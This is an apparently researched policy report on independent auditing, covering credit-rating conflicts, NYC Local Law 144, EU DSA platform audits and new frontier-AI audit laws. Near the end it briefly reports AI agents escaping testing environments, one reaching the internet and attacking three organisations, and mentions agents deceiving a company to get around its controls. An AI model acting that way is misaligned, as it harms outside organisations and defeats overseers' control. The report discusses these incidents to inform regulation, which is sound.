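The conflict did far more damage in the years before 2008. Banks bundled thousands of home loans into securities and divided each bundle into slices, with the riskier slices taking the first losses. They paid the agencies to rate the slices, and many got AAA, the highest grade. In the opinion piece *Don't let independent AI audits provide a false sense of safety*, AI policy researcher Scholl writes that if an analyst thought a package did not deserve AAA, the bank would take it to a more compliant agency. Former Moody's employees told the US government's Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission that the company had come to put revenue and market share first. The commission found that 83% of the mortgage securities Moody's rated AAA in 2006 later lost that grade.

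Going back to payment by investors would not remove the conflict entirely. An investor who already owns a bond wants it to have a high rating. *Investor-Paid Credit Ratings and Conflicts of Interest* (CLS Blue Sky Blog, 2018) describes an experiment in which participants' ratings leaned towards what suited the paying investor's position. The bias was smaller when the rated company had more sophisticated investors.

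### Shopping among honest examiners

Auditor shopping can produce misleading results even when no examiner is dishonest or lenient. Suppose a company with an unsafe product can approach five honest examiners, who work independently and each have a 20% chance of wrongly passing it. The chance that all five fail it is 0.8⁵, or about 33%, so the chance that at least one passes it is about 67%. The company can then publish the pass and withhold the other results.

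| Examiners the company can try | Chance that at least one passes the unsafe product |
|---|---|
| 1 | 20% |
| 2 | 36% |
| 3 | 49% |
| 5 | 67% |
| 10 | 89% |

Shopping for an examiner also makes a pass less informative. Suppose 200 of 1,000 models are unsafe, and each examiner passes 95% of the safe models and 20% of the unsafe ones. If each developer has to accept a single examiner, 760 safe models and 40 unsafe ones pass, so 5% of the passed models are unsafe. If each developer can try all five examiners, nearly all 800 safe models and about 134 unsafe ones pass. The unsafe share rises to 14%, even though the examiners are as accurate as before.

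Skreta and Veldkamp used this effect in 2009 to explain why inflated ratings became a serious problem only shortly before the financial crisis, even though issuers had been paying for ratings since the 1970s. In their model, every agency gives an unbiased forecast of what an asset is worth, and the issuer decides which ratings to publish. Agencies largely agree about a simple bond, so the issuer gains little by shopping around. They disagree more about a complicated mortgage security, so the best of several ratings is likely to be too high. More competition between agencies makes the problem worse, because the issuer has more ratings to choose from.

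The 67% figure holds only if the examiners' mistakes are independent. If all five used the same faulty test, they would tend to pass the same unsafe products, and a developer would gain little by going from one to another. AI is closer to the complicated security than to the simple bond, because AI evaluators often disagree. When several organisations reported scores for the same model and test, Reuel and colleagues found notable differences in about half the cases.

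Readers could account for a company's shopping around for a favorable examiner if they knew how many it had tried. Companies had a similar advantage in METR's assessment of four developers, because they had the right to withdraw without public disclosure.

### Bias that examiners do not notice

Moore and colleagues argued in 2006 that most auditors who favour their clients do not realise it. People with a stake in a conclusion pay more attention to evidence that supports it and look harder for faults in evidence that does not. They are also more willing to accept slanted figures from someone else than to produce them, and auditors mostly judge figures that the client has prepared.

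Small concessions can then grow. An auditor may let a borderline practice pass one year. If the client goes slightly further the next year, the auditor cannot object without admitting an earlier mistake. After a few years, the two may be hiding the problem together. An AI evaluator who reviews a developer's risk reports every year could come under the same pressure.

In *Conflict of interest and the intrusion of bias* (2010), Moore, Tanlu and Bazerman tested whether auditors' judgments depend on who hires them. They gave 139 auditors at one of the four largest accounting firms five invented cases in which the accounting rules gave no clear answer. Half were told to imagine that the company had hired them, and the other half that an outside investor had. Auditors in the first group approved the company's accounts 29% of the time, compared with 21% in the second, a statistically significant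 difference. The groups did not differ significantly when they had to work out the right figures themselves.

In another experiment, people who were not auditors advised either the buyer or the seller of a company. The researchers then asked them for a private estimate of the company's value and paid a bonus for estimates close to an expert panel's, which was $14 million. Sellers' advisers estimated $17.6 million on average, and buyers' advisers $9.8 million. Participants knew that their role had influenced them but underestimated by how much. Private estimates did not differ significantly between advisers paid a fixed fee and those paid a share of the gains.

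These advisers had been asked to take a side, which auditors are not supposed to do, so the experiment probably exaggerates the effect on a professional. It still suggests that a fixed fee, or no fee at all, may not keep an examiner impartial if they come to see the client's success as their own. Heavier penalties for fraud would not help much either, because auditors who believe they are being fair have no reason to think the penalties apply to them.

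Disclosing a conflict of interest can make advice worse. Moore and colleagues cite research in which advisers gave more biased advice once the recipient knew about their conflict. The lowest of the AI Assurance Levels would only require auditors to disclose their conflicts.

### Whether reputation and liability are enough

Defenders of the existing system reply that an auditor has little to sell except its reputation, and that investors can sue if it approves false accounts. A large firm should therefore be willing to lose a client to protect its reputation. By this argument, Andersen had good reason to refuse to approve Enron's accounts, because Enron provided less than 1% of Andersen's annual revenue of about $9.3 billion.

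Andersen's clients did punish it, as the theory predicts, but the threat of punishment had not stopped it from approving Enron's accounts. One reason is that the firm and its staff had different interests. Enron was a small part of Andersen's business but a large part of the work of David Duncan, who earned over $1 million for it. An auditor also risks an immediate quarrel with the client by objecting, while a scandal may never happen.

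The change at S&P is a cleaner test because S&P had the same reputation to protect before and after July 1974, yet its ratings rose when issuers began to pay. Inspections are also informative, because they should have had little to improve if reputation and the threat of lawsuits had already made audits as good as they could reasonably be.

The penalties are often smaller than people who make this argument assume. In 1995 Congress changed the law so that an auditor generally pays only for its own share of the damage in a securities fraud. Before then, it could be made to pay for all of it. The accountants of FTX, a cryptocurrency exchange that collapsed in 2022, paid a $745,000 fine, according to Scholl. Rating agencies that refused to give AAA grades would have lost business at once, while the penalties for giving them came years later and never threatened the agencies' survival. Since only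 four very large accounting firms remain, governments are reluctant to let another fail.

Reputation may still prevent many bad audits, though nobody can tell how many from the known failures. But it failed in some of the cases where investors most needed it.

### What is different about AI

Reputation and liability are likely to be weaker checks on auditors in AI. Andersen could have dropped Enron as a client and kept more than 99% of its revenue. An evaluator whose work was evenly divided among four developers would lose a quarter of it by offending one. Even an evaluator that takes no payment can lose the access it needs.

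The shortage of evaluators gives developers less room to shop around. In the example above, a developer's chance of getting an undeserved pass is 67% with five qualified evaluators to choose from, but 36% with two. However, a regulator would find it hard to close an incompetent evaluator, or to rotate evaluators regularly, if nobody else could do the work.

Accountants also have detailed rules to apply, and they can confirm a bank balance with the bank. AI auditors have no generally accepted criteria for deciding whether a developer is safe enough, so they have to rely more on judgement. This leaves more room for unconscious bias and for honest disagreements that a developer can exploit.

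The restriction on consulting would be easier to apply to AI, because a rule against combining consulting with evaluation would not require any advance in the science of testing AI. Accenture, which was once Andersen's consulting arm, has business with Anthropic that complicates its subsidiary Faculty's role as an evaluator there.

The most serious difference is that the worst AI failures may be rare. Companies go bankrupt and correct their accounts often enough for investors to learn which auditors miss problems. But if an AI auditor approves a model with a 1% chance of causing a disaster each year, there is about a 90% chance that no disaster happens in ten years. During that time, the auditor looks as reliable as a stricter competitor and is probably more popular with developers. If a disaster does happen, the damage could far exceed what the auditor could pay. Inspectors can find poor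 work by reviewing an auditor's files, without waiting for a disaster, but no equivalent of the PCAOB inspects AI evaluators.

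## Compulsory audits of algorithms in New York City and on Europe's largest platforms

Two laws already make companies hire outside auditors for their algorithms, though these auditors have far fewer settled rules to apply than accountants do. New York City has required bias audits of automated hiring tools since July 2023. The European Union requires yearly audits of the largest online platforms, and the first reports came out at the end of 2024. Both laws have been in effect long enough to show how companies and auditors respond, though neither concerns the safety of frontier models.

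### How New York measures bias

New York City's Local Law 144 bars employers and employment agencies from using an automated tool to choose between candidates for a job or promotion unless an independent auditor has tested it for bias within the past year. They must also publish a summary of the audit and tell candidates about the tool at least ten business days before using it (Langley, *NYC Local Law 144*, 2026). Fines start at $500 for a first violation (*Designing for Ethical AI*, 2026).

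The auditor calculates an impact ratio for each sex and each racial or ethnic group. The ratio is the share of the group that the tool selects, divided by the share it selects from the most successful group. If a tool selects 80 of 200 men (40%) and 45 of 150 women (30%), the impact ratio is 30 ÷ 40 = 0.75 for women and 1 for men.

In American discrimination cases, a ratio below 0.8 is a common warning sign, but Local Law 144 sets no minimum ratio. An employer can publish a ratio of 0.40 and keep using the tool, though a rejected applicant might sue under other laws. The ratio also doesn't measure how well a tool identifies good applicants. A tool that picked applicants at random would be useless for hiring but would score close to 1 for every large group.

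The city prescribes the calculation, but according to *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024), auditors decide how to get access to the algorithm, what evidence to collect and how to interpret it. In *What we learned while automating bias detection in AI hiring systems* (2025), Galdon Clavell and González Sendino, whose company makes software for these audits, also raised concerns about the reliability of the data.

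### Why so few employers published an audit

For *Null Compliance* (2024), Wright, Muenster and colleagues had 155 students search for the audits and candidate notices of 391 employers, much as a job applicant might. Only 18 employers had posted an audit, and 13 had posted a notice. Another count, cited in *Auditing the Use of Language Models to Guide Hiring Decisions* (2024), found 19 audits in the law's first six months.

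This is largely because employers decide for themselves whether the law applies. It covers a tool only if the tool substantially assists or replaces human judgement. Under the city's rules, this means that the tool's output is the only factor in a decision, counts for more than any other factor, or can overrule a person's conclusion. An employer whose recruiters give the software's score the same weight as an interview can therefore decide that it needs no audit, and it doesn't have to publish or explain that decision.

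Outsiders then cannot tell an exempt employer from one that is breaking the law, a situation Wright and colleagues call "null compliance". The rate of compliance with the duty to publish an audit could be anywhere from less than 5%, if all 391 employers used tools that the law covers, to 100%, if only the 18 that published audits did.

Nearly all the audits they found reported impact ratios above 0.8. The tools may have been fair, but employers with worse results had good reason not to publish them. Publishing a ratio of 0.6 would help a rejected applicant's lawyer, and an employer could avoid doing so by deciding that the law did not cover the tool or by no longer using it. The published audits are therefore weak evidence about hiring tools in general.

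### What the state comptroller found

In December 2025 New York State's comptroller, Thomas DiNapoli, published a review of how New York City's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection had enforced Local Law 144. The review covered July 2023 to June 2025, according to Timko and Schmidt's *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*. DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) reported that the review called enforcement "ineffective" and criticised the department's handling of complaints.

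The comptroller's staff reviewed 32 companies and found 17 instances of possible non-compliance, while the department had found one, according to RiskTemplate's *NYC Local Law 144 Explained* (2026). The department had particular trouble when employers did not disclose that they used AI or did not post an audit, according to a comptroller's newsletter reposted by 100percentbronx (2025). Enforcement matters most in these cases, because an employer that has posted its audit has already done most of what the law requires.

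The department has agreed to most of the comptroller's recommendations, and DLA Piper warned employers that enforcement could become stricter. Better handling of complaints will help only if applicants know that software screened them, and many don't. To prove a violation, the department would also need internal records or interviews to find out how much weight recruiters gave to a score.

### How Europe's platforms hire their auditors

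Under the Digital Services Act (DSA), the European Commission, not the platform, decides whether the audit duty applies. The Commission designates each online platform and search engine with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU, and Article 37 requires the company to hire and pay an independent auditor every year. The auditor checks dozens of obligations, from handling reports of illegal content to reducing "systemic risks" such as harm to elections or public health.

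Prighter's *Due Diligence obligations for a transparent and safe online environment* reproduces the DSA's independence rules for auditors. An auditor must not have sold the company other services related to the matters under audit in the 12 months before the audit, and must promise not to do so for 12 months afterwards. It cannot audit the same company under the DSA for more than ten consecutive years, and its fee cannot depend on the result. The ten-year limit applies to the whole firm, whereas American accounting law only requires the lead partner to rotate. But the platform chooses its auditor and can replace it after one year. The firm can also audit the same company's financial accounts, because the ban on other services does not cover that work.

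Three large accounting firms, EY, Deloitte and KPMG, carried out 17 of the first 19 audits, according to *What are DSA audits doing for systemic risk enforcement?* (Albert, 2025). The exceptions were the audits of Wikipedia and X. The table shows which firm audited some of the platforms.

| Auditor | Clients in 2024 | Later changes |
|---|---|---|
| EY | Facebook, Instagram, YouTube, Pinterest, Snapchat, Google Search | None of these left in 2025 |
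| KPMG | TikTok, AliExpress | AliExpress left in 2025 |
| Deloitte | LinkedIn, Booking.com | Audited Shein in 2026 |
| FTI Consulting | X | X left for BDO in 2025; FTI audited Pornhub and AliExpress in 2026 |

### What the auditors concluded

For each obligation, an auditor can give a positive, "positive with comments" or negative conclusion, or decline to conclude. A single negative conclusion makes the overall opinion negative. KPMG's *Analysis of the 2024 Digital Services Act audit reports* (2025) found that only Wikipedia had no negative conclusions in the first round. KPMG's *Analysis of the 2024/2025 Digital Services Act audit reports* (2026) found that 19 of 23 services received a negative overall opinion in the second. Only the pornography site Stripchat received a fully positive opinion, while Snapchat's was positive with comments. The auditor of Facebook and Instagram gave no overall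 opinion on either. Temu and the pornography site XNXX had not published their reports by December 2025.

Nearly every platform receives the same overall verdict, so it does little to separate good platforms from bad ones. The conclusions on individual obligations are more informative. Between the two rounds, the share of positive conclusions rose from 72% to 79% and the share of negative ones fell from 11% to 6%. KPMG, which audits TikTok, describes this as steady improvement. But the percentages exclude obligations on which the auditor declined to conclude, so the results would also look better if auditors stopped judging the most contested ones. The four platforms added in the second round may also have affected the results.

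The counts also depend on how an auditor reports. Wikipedia had no negative conclusions in 2024 but the highest share of any platform in 2025. Its auditor gave one opinion on each article of the law, and KPMG applied that opinion to every obligation within the article, so one fault could count several times.

The pattern across obligations is clearer. These are KPMG's figures for 2025:

| Obligation | Positive | Positive with comments | Negative | No conclusion |
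|---|---|---|---|---|
| Promptly tell people what was decided about content they reported, and how to appeal | 19% | 19% | 43% | 19% |
| Keep the documents behind the risk assessment | 87% | 9% | 4% | 0% |
| Identify and assess systemic risks | 32% | 45% | 5% | 18% |
| Take reasonable and effective measures against those risks | 30% | 43% | 9% | 17% |

Auditors failed many platforms for sending late or incomplete notices, which they could check against records. They seldom failed one for misjudging its risks to society, though assessing those risks well is much harder than sending notices. They often passed the platform and suggested improvements. This is more likely because auditors had no definite standard for judging risk assessments than because platforms are better at assessing risks than at sending notices.

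### Who decides what compliance means

The DSA uses many words that an auditor has to interpret, such as "timely" and "frequently". In *Shortcomings of the first DSA Audits*, Holznagel examined how auditors interpreted these words in the first round of audits.

The main examples are EY's audits of Facebook and YouTube. EY copied the text of the law as its audit criteria and added Facebook's own definitions where they existed. Under its contract with Facebook's owner, Meta, EY would not give opinions on legal interpretation. Facebook defined handling a complaint "without undue delay" as handling it within 72 hours, and "frequently" posting illegal content as committing seven violations in a year, after which it would block the user for 24 hours. Holznagel found no case where EY called one of Facebook's definitions inadequate.

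An auditor who accepts a platform's own definitions checks whether the company keeps its own rules. The Commission is partly to blame for this. Deloitte's *Internet Regulation Updater* pointed out that the final audit rules base the criteria on the platform's internal benchmarks, and that the Commission had removed wording that would have let auditors substitute their own. Holznagel argues that auditors must interpret the law anyway, because Article 37 asks them to assess compliance with the law rather than with the company's reading of it.

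Without shared criteria, the same verdict can mean different things. DSA Observatory's *DSA Audits* compared how auditors of eight platforms checked compliance with the duty to let influencers label paid posts. The auditors interpreted the duty differently, and some checked it more rigorously than others, but all eight platforms passed.

The audit reports also describe little testing. For one duty, EY wrote that it had inspected "a submission" to Facebook's system for reporting illegal content and confirmed that a receipt went out. Holznagel wanted auditors to submit many reports to such systems and watch what happened. EY also declined to give an opinion on "the design, operation, and monitoring of the algorithmic systems", and KPMG and Deloitte made similar statements. Recommendation algorithms decide what most users see, so the audits left out much of what people hoped they would examine.

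FTI's audit of X suggests that auditors can test compliance with a legal requirement even when its wording is vague. The DSA requires terms and conditions to be in clear and plain language. FTI ran readability tests on X's terms and stated its benchmark, so readers could see what would have counted as a failure.

### Auditors who decline to judge

In the first round, auditors gave no opinion on several obligations at nine of the 19 services, usually because the Commission was already investigating the platform. EY skipped 14 provisions at Facebook, including those on systemic risk assessment, child protection and deceptive design. KPMG skipped six at TikTok.

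The auditors argued that the Commission might hold evidence they had not seen. The European Contact Group, an industry coalition that includes EY, Deloitte, KPMG and BDO, had advised this approach. Albert suspects that the auditors also feared legal trouble if the Commission later contradicted them. Their argument has some merit, since it is risky to vouch for a company when a regulator may have proof against it. But EY, which reported that Facebook had cooperated fully, could have given a conclusion limited to the evidence it saw, as FTI did at X. Holznagel finds nothing in Article 37 that allows auditors to skip these obligations.

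Many of the auditors' reports for 2026, which began to appear in late November, still leave out areas under investigation, according to *5 Things to Know About the Digital Services Act 2026 Risk Reports* (Scott and Jahangir, 2026). KPMG declined to judge how TikTok protects minors or lets users report illegal content. Deloitte excluded seven areas from its audit of Shein. Investigations can last for years, so the platforms that regulators most suspect may go through several audits without an auditor's judgment on the conduct under investigation.

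### How X changed its auditor

In 2024 FTI was the only auditor to give negative conclusions on the duties to assess and reduce systemic risks. It found, for example, that X had not properly assessed how its recommendation system and advertising affected those risks. X said it had separately assessed the risks from its use of data, but never gave FTI that assessment. X refused to carry out FTI's recommendations on these duties, citing the Commission's open investigation and uncertainty about the law. For 2025 X hired BDO, which gave no conclusions on the obligations the Commission was investigating.

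KPMG found that X received no negative conclusions on individual obligations that year. BDO still gave a negative overall opinion, but only because of the number of open investigations. FTI's overall opinion in the other year was also negative, but it was based on specific faults.

The law allows a platform to change auditors, and X may have had other reasons for doing so. AliExpress also changed auditors in 2025. By 2026 its auditor was FTI, which concluded that the company had not shown that its measures against illegal and counterfeit goods worked well enough. A new auditor is therefore not always more lenient, but a company that wanted a more lenient one could find it, because the industry group's published advice made BDO's approach easy to predict.

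The DSA requires platforms to keep a public archive of advertisements that researchers can search with software, through an interface called an API. Even FTI gave X a positive conclusion on its archive, although FTI's auditors had tried the API and received an error message. X then cited that conclusion in its defence when the Commission accused it of breaking the archive rule.

In its *Commission Decision of 5.12.2025* (2025), the European Commission replied that it did not have to accept an audit "at face-value" and pointed to the failed test. Its own staff had also tried the API repeatedly and got the same kind of error, even with an account that cost $100 a month. The Commission fined X €120 million for this and two other breaches. As in Gujarat, somebody had to repeat the measurement to find out that a pass was undeserved. FTI's report still helped because it recorded the failed test,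 which the Commission could use as evidence.

In July 2026 the Commission accepted X's plan to fix the archive and give researchers better access to data. X has six months to make the changes, and must then submit an outside audit of them and carry out every recommendation, according to The Brussels Times' *EU accepts X's overhaul plan but flags critical gaps in compliance*. In 2024, X could refuse FTI's recommendations. The board of national regulators that advises the Commission still considered the new audit arrangements insufficient.

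### Two problems with different remedies

Audits required by law can find few problems because companies avoid being audited, or because the standard is too vague for anyone to fail. New York's problem is mainly that employers avoid being audited. The city's formula is exact, and improving it would not change anything for employers that have decided they are exempt. The city could require every employer that uses screening software to file either an audit or a signed explanation of why it needs none. Officials could then check a sample of the explanations. A law that let AI developers decide whether their own models were dangerous enough to need an audit would have the same weakness as New York's.

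The EU closed that route by naming the platforms, but its duties are broad and auditors apply them using the platforms' own definitions. Adding more platforms would only produce more reports of the same kind. Regulators would need to state what counts as a failure. The Commission began to do this for child safety in guidelines it issued in July 2025, and most platforms now compare their practices with them, according to Scott and Jahangir. Pornhub still refuses to check ages across its whole site, arguing that this would push people towards less safe sites. FTI rejected that argument and judged Pornhub non-compliant on protecting minors for the second year running.

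Each law also has a milder form of the other's problem. New York sets no pass mark, so an employer that publishes a very poor ratio has still met its duty to have an audit. In Europe, a platform cannot exempt itself, but its auditor can leave an obligation out of the audit once an investigation begins.

On 4 December 2026 the Commission asked the public for evidence on how well the DSA works, for an evaluation it aims to finish by November 2027. The Brussels Times' *EU seeks public input on key digital law amid mixed outcomes* (2026) lists complaint handling and codes of conduct among the parts of the law under review, but not the yearly audits.

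## Audit duties in the new AI laws of Illinois, New York, California and the European Union

Lawmakers have begun to write audit duties for frontier AI, in addition to those for hiring software in New York City's law and for online platforms in the DSA. On 6 July 2026, Illinois governor JB Pritzker signed the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act (SB 315), according to Digital Policy Alert's *Illinois Governor signed Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*. It is the first law in the United States to require yearly independent audits of large frontier developers, as the law firm Wilson Sonsini noted. The audits begin in 2028.

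### Whom Illinois will audit, and who picks the auditor

The duty applies to a company that has trained, or started training, a model using more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations. The company and its affiliates must also have had more than $500 million in combined revenue in the previous calendar year. Under the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, the count of operations includes the original training run, fine-tuning and reinforcement learning.

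This threshold may leave out some very capable models. IT之家 reported that Anthropic used fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train most of the Claude models it released in 2026. If that count includes every stage of training, those models are not frontier models under the Act. One model above the threshold brings the whole company under the law, but the safety framework that the auditor checks has to cover only models above the threshold. The revenue test also leaves out well-funded start-ups with little revenue.

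The developer chooses the auditor and may pay for the audit. No state agency has to approve the choice, and auditors need no licence. The developer cannot hire an auditor if either "has a financial interest in the other party", and the fee cannot depend on the results. The auditor must be competent and have experience employing or contracting experts in frontier model safety.

The Act does not define "financial interest". Owning shares would presumably count, but a large commercial agreement like the one between Accenture and Anthropic might not. The term cannot cover every payment, since the Act allows the audit fee. Unlike the DSA, the Act has no waiting period between consulting and auditing, and no limit on how long an auditor can keep a client.

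A developer can change auditors every year. It must publish an audit report within 30 days of receiving it, but the Act has no rule about dismissing an auditor before the report is finished. A developer that expected a bad report could dismiss the auditor and hire another, and the public might never find out.

### What the auditor can see and judge

The auditor is entitled to "all materials reasonably necessary" for the audit, including unredacted versions of everything the developer has published under the Act. The developer can make the auditor work on its premises and restrict copying and note-taking. The Act does not mention interviews with staff or access to the models. An auditor could argue that both are reasonably necessary, but no official is responsible for settling such a dispute during the audit.

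The auditor judges whether the developer has "substantially complied" with the section of the Act on safety frameworks. The framework must describe how the developer approaches ten subjects, including its thresholds for dangerous capabilities, the security of its model weights and the risks of internal use. The audit report must describe any material departures from the requirements and assess the developer's internal controls in detail. The auditor does not have to decide whether the framework is good enough to prevent a catastrophe, so a developer could set its danger thresholds very high, follow its framework and pass. EY's audits of Facebook had the same weakness.

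The same section forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, unless the developer made them reasonably and in good faith. This clause could make the audits more demanding, because an auditor who checked compliance with it would have to compare the company's public claims with its internal evidence. METR made such a comparison when it reviewed Anthropic's August risk report. But a developer could try to narrow the auditor's task by contract, as Meta did when it kept legal interpretation out of EY's work.

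The duty to report safety incidents is in a different section of the Act, so the audit does not cover whether a developer reported them. Few incidents would have to be reported. Loss of control over a model counts only if it causes death or bodily injury, and the Hugging Face attack caused neither. OpenAI would have had to report that attack only if the agents had deceived the company to get around its controls, in a way that showed a materially higher risk of catastrophe. The Act defines a catastrophe as a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes more than $1 billion in damage.

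### What Illinois publishes and punishes

The developer publishes a summary and a redacted copy of the audit report. It may redact what is necessary to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, and it must describe and justify the redactions as far as those concerns allow. The state's emergency management agency and attorney general also receive the redacted version and can ask for access to the report, but the Act again specifies "with redactions". Legislators seem to have expected officials to obtain some unredacted reports, because another clause exempts any in the state's possession from freedom of information requests, but they did not give officials a clear right to demand one.

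This is a serious weakness. Unlike a bank's regulator, Illinois officials may know no more about the findings than the public does.

Only the attorney general can sue. A developer that has no audit done, fails to publish the report or breaks its own framework faces a penalty of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. There is no penalty for rejecting the auditor's recommendations. For a company with $500 million in annual revenue, a $1 million fine is 0.2% of revenue. Brundage and colleagues expect a single audit at their second assurance level to cost about the same amount, so the fine alone gives a developer little reason to pay for a thorough audit.

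### California and New York

California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act are very similar to Illinois's law apart from the audit, according to DLA Piper. All three require large developers to publish safety frameworks, issue reports on new models, and send state officials risk assessments and incident reports.

| | California | New York | Illinois |
|---|---|---|---|
| In force | January 2026 | January 2027 | January 2027, with frameworks and audits from 2028 |
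| Independent audit | None | None | Yearly |
| Usual deadline for reporting an incident | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million | $1 million, then $3 million |

The law firm Akerman argued that neither California nor New York has a clear way to verify that a developer follows its own framework. Employees may partly make up for this in California, where the law protects certain whistleblowers. New York's law has no whistleblower provisions, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026), but it creates an oversight office in the state's financial regulator.

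California and New York both considered requiring audits before passing laws without them. In 2024, California's legislature passed SB 1047, which would have required yearly audits from 2026. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill, objecting mainly that it singled out the largest and most expensive models whether or not people used them in risky settings. An early version of California's SB 53 would have required audits from 2030, but legislators removed the requirement shortly before passing the bill in September 2025. New York's RAISE Act also originally required a yearly audit, but legislators removed that requirement before passing the bill in June 2025.

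The 2030 date suggests that SB 53's supporters doubted there would be enough qualified auditors before then. Industry pressure probably mattered too. The journalist Rebecca Kern said in Broadband Breakfast's *Who Determines the Rules, Who Pays for the Infrastructure?* (2026) that Anthropic and OpenAI helped shape the legislation in both New York and Illinois. The audit requirement remained after the negotiations in Illinois, so by 2026 the two companies may have been more willing to accept an audit, at least if they could choose the auditor.

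### When Europe's code requires outside evaluators

The EU's AI Act places its strictest duties for general-purpose AI on developers of models with "systemic risk". It presumes that a model has this risk if training took more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of the Illinois threshold, so it is more likely than the Illinois law to cover efficiently trained models. Developers of models with systemic risk must evaluate them and reduce the risks they find, but the Act itself does not require outsiders to do any of the testing.

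That requirement comes from the Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, which the European Commission published in July 2025. Companies can sign and follow the Code to show that they comply with the Act. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed, while Meta refused. A company that does not sign has to show compliance by other means.

Signatories to the Code must have independent external evaluators test a model for systemic risks, in addition to testing it themselves. The Code allows two exceptions. A company can skip outside evaluation of a risk if the model is about as safe as, or safer than, one that has already gone through the full process. It can also proceed without outside evaluators if it searched early for qualified ones, for example through a public call lasting 20 business days, and could not appoint any. In that case, it must allow for the added uncertainty when it decides whether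 the risk is acceptable.

The first exception depends on a comparison that the company itself makes. The second could apply often, because few organisations can test for some of the most serious risks. But unlike New York City's employers, a company that relies on either exception has to justify it in a report to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises general-purpose models.

As in Illinois, the developer appoints the examiner. The Code requires evaluators to have relevant expertise and secure systems, and to agree to protect confidential information. Their access must be appropriate to the risk and the testing method. The Code's examples of access include a model's internal workings, but evaluators have no fixed list of what they can insist on. One company could decide that a study of deception needs white-box access, while another could offer only the model's answers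 and call that appropriate. Charnock and colleagues proposed their three access levels to narrow this choice.

After release, signatories to the Code must also give some outside evaluators free access to the most capable version of the model and to a version with the fewest safeguards. Signatories may not retaliate against evaluators who publish their findings, as long as the evaluators follow certain rules, such as giving notice of security flaws. The company sends its full report on the model to the AI Office but has to publish at most a summary, and only where this helps to assess or reduce the risk.

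### What the Commission can do itself

Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to enforce these duties. It can demand documents from a developer, and if they are not enough to judge compliance, or if it needs to investigate a systemic risk, it can evaluate the model or appoint independent experts to do so. For the evaluation, it can require access to the model through an API or to its source code. It can then order the developer to reduce a risk, or to restrict or withdraw the model. Fines reach 3% of worldwide yearly turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, and refusing access is itself an offence. A company with $10 billion in yearly revenue could face a fine of about $300 million, compared with $1 million for a first violation in Illinois.

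When the European Commission evaluates a model, the developer does not choose or pay the examiner and cannot edit the conclusions. But the Commission uses this power case by case, so a developer may go for years without an evaluation. Confidentiality rules could also keep much of the evidence from the public.

The Hugging Face attack may become the first major test. Anthropic also disclosed over the summer that its Claude model had reached the internet during testing and attacked three organisations. Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes* reports that the Commission asked OpenAI and Anthropic for information in October and plans to open formal proceedings as early as December, though it could wait until January. A spokesperson said the Commission had so far only requested information and was assessing the replies. This was still the position on 6 December,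 when Stanciuc (2026) reported on the plans in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*.

*'AI must remain under human direction'* (Constantin, 2026) reports that lawyers disagree about whether the AI Act covers these incidents. The Act exempts research, testing and development before a model goes on the market, and OpenAI's agents were taking an internal test. Bloomberg's sources said the incidents could still count as a failure to assess risk during internal research. If the exemption applies, the Commission will have little power over the unreleased models that caused most of the trouble. If it does not, the Commission could ask how OpenAI's managers responded to the early warnings, a question METR and Redwood had no mandate to investigate.

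### The federal bills

The United States has no federal law requiring audits of frontier developers, and the White House accord is voluntary. In June 2026, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released a discussion draft of the Great American AI Act, which included a form of third-party audit. The House Democratic Commission on AI opposed it within hours, according to DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026). The most disputed provision would have overridden for three years state laws on how companies build AI models.

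On 23 July Obernolte and Trahan introduced a revised version of the safety provisions as the FRONTIER Act. Its yearly compliance audit uses much of the same wording as the Illinois law. The developer would choose and pay the auditor, with the same bans on financial interests and on fees that depend on the result. The auditor would check whether the company follows its own framework. The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) goes further than Illinois in several respects:

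| | Illinois | FRONTIER Act, July text |
|---|---|---|
| Companies audited | More than $500 million in revenue in the previous year | More than $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in spending on AI development over three years |
| Auditor's access | Necessary materials | Necessary materials, records, staff and systems |
| Loss of control of a model | Reportable if it causes death or injury | Always reportable |
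| Maximum penalty | $1 million, then $3 million | $1 million per violation, with each day counted separately |

The spending test would cover a company that builds large models but has few customers. The daily penalty would also discourage developers from skipping the audit, since a 30-day delay could cost $30 million. The bill is unclear about how much of the report the government would see. One clause gives officials a redacted copy, but another requires the developer to send the new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security an unredacted copy of anything it redacts.

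The largest developers would also need a licensed private verifier to judge whether their safeguards were adequate. The Secretary of Commerce could suspend work on a model that posed an imminent catastrophic risk, so a serious finding could lead to a suspension.

### The arguments over compulsory audits

The Democratic congressman Sam Liccardo said that both large developers and safety advocates support audits (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*). AVERI, where Brundage works, wants audits for all frontier developers. Its director of US policy, Nat Purser, argued that oversight gets harder as models grow more powerful (Associated Press, 2026, *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms*). In a press release reproduced by Capitol Releases, Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI called the FRONTIER Act "by far the best AI safety bill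 ever introduced", though he noted that it still had flaws.

Matt Schruers, who heads the technology trade group CCIA, said at a panel that lawmakers should first define what an audit would measure and against what standard (Keith, 2026, *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*). The first DSA audits, which lacked shared criteria, support this objection. But auditors don't need a general standard of AI safety to check whether a company ran the tests it promised, so the objection is a better argument for starting with narrow audits than for having none.

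There may also be too few qualified assessors. *National AI Rules Should Not Become a Privilege for Incumbents*, from the newsletter amuse on X, compares the problem to a city where only three firms may inspect bridges, so a shortage of inspectors effectively bans building. The comparison does not fit the compliance audit very well, because a developer would not need a completed audit before releasing a model. A shortage would more likely make audits late or superficial than block products.

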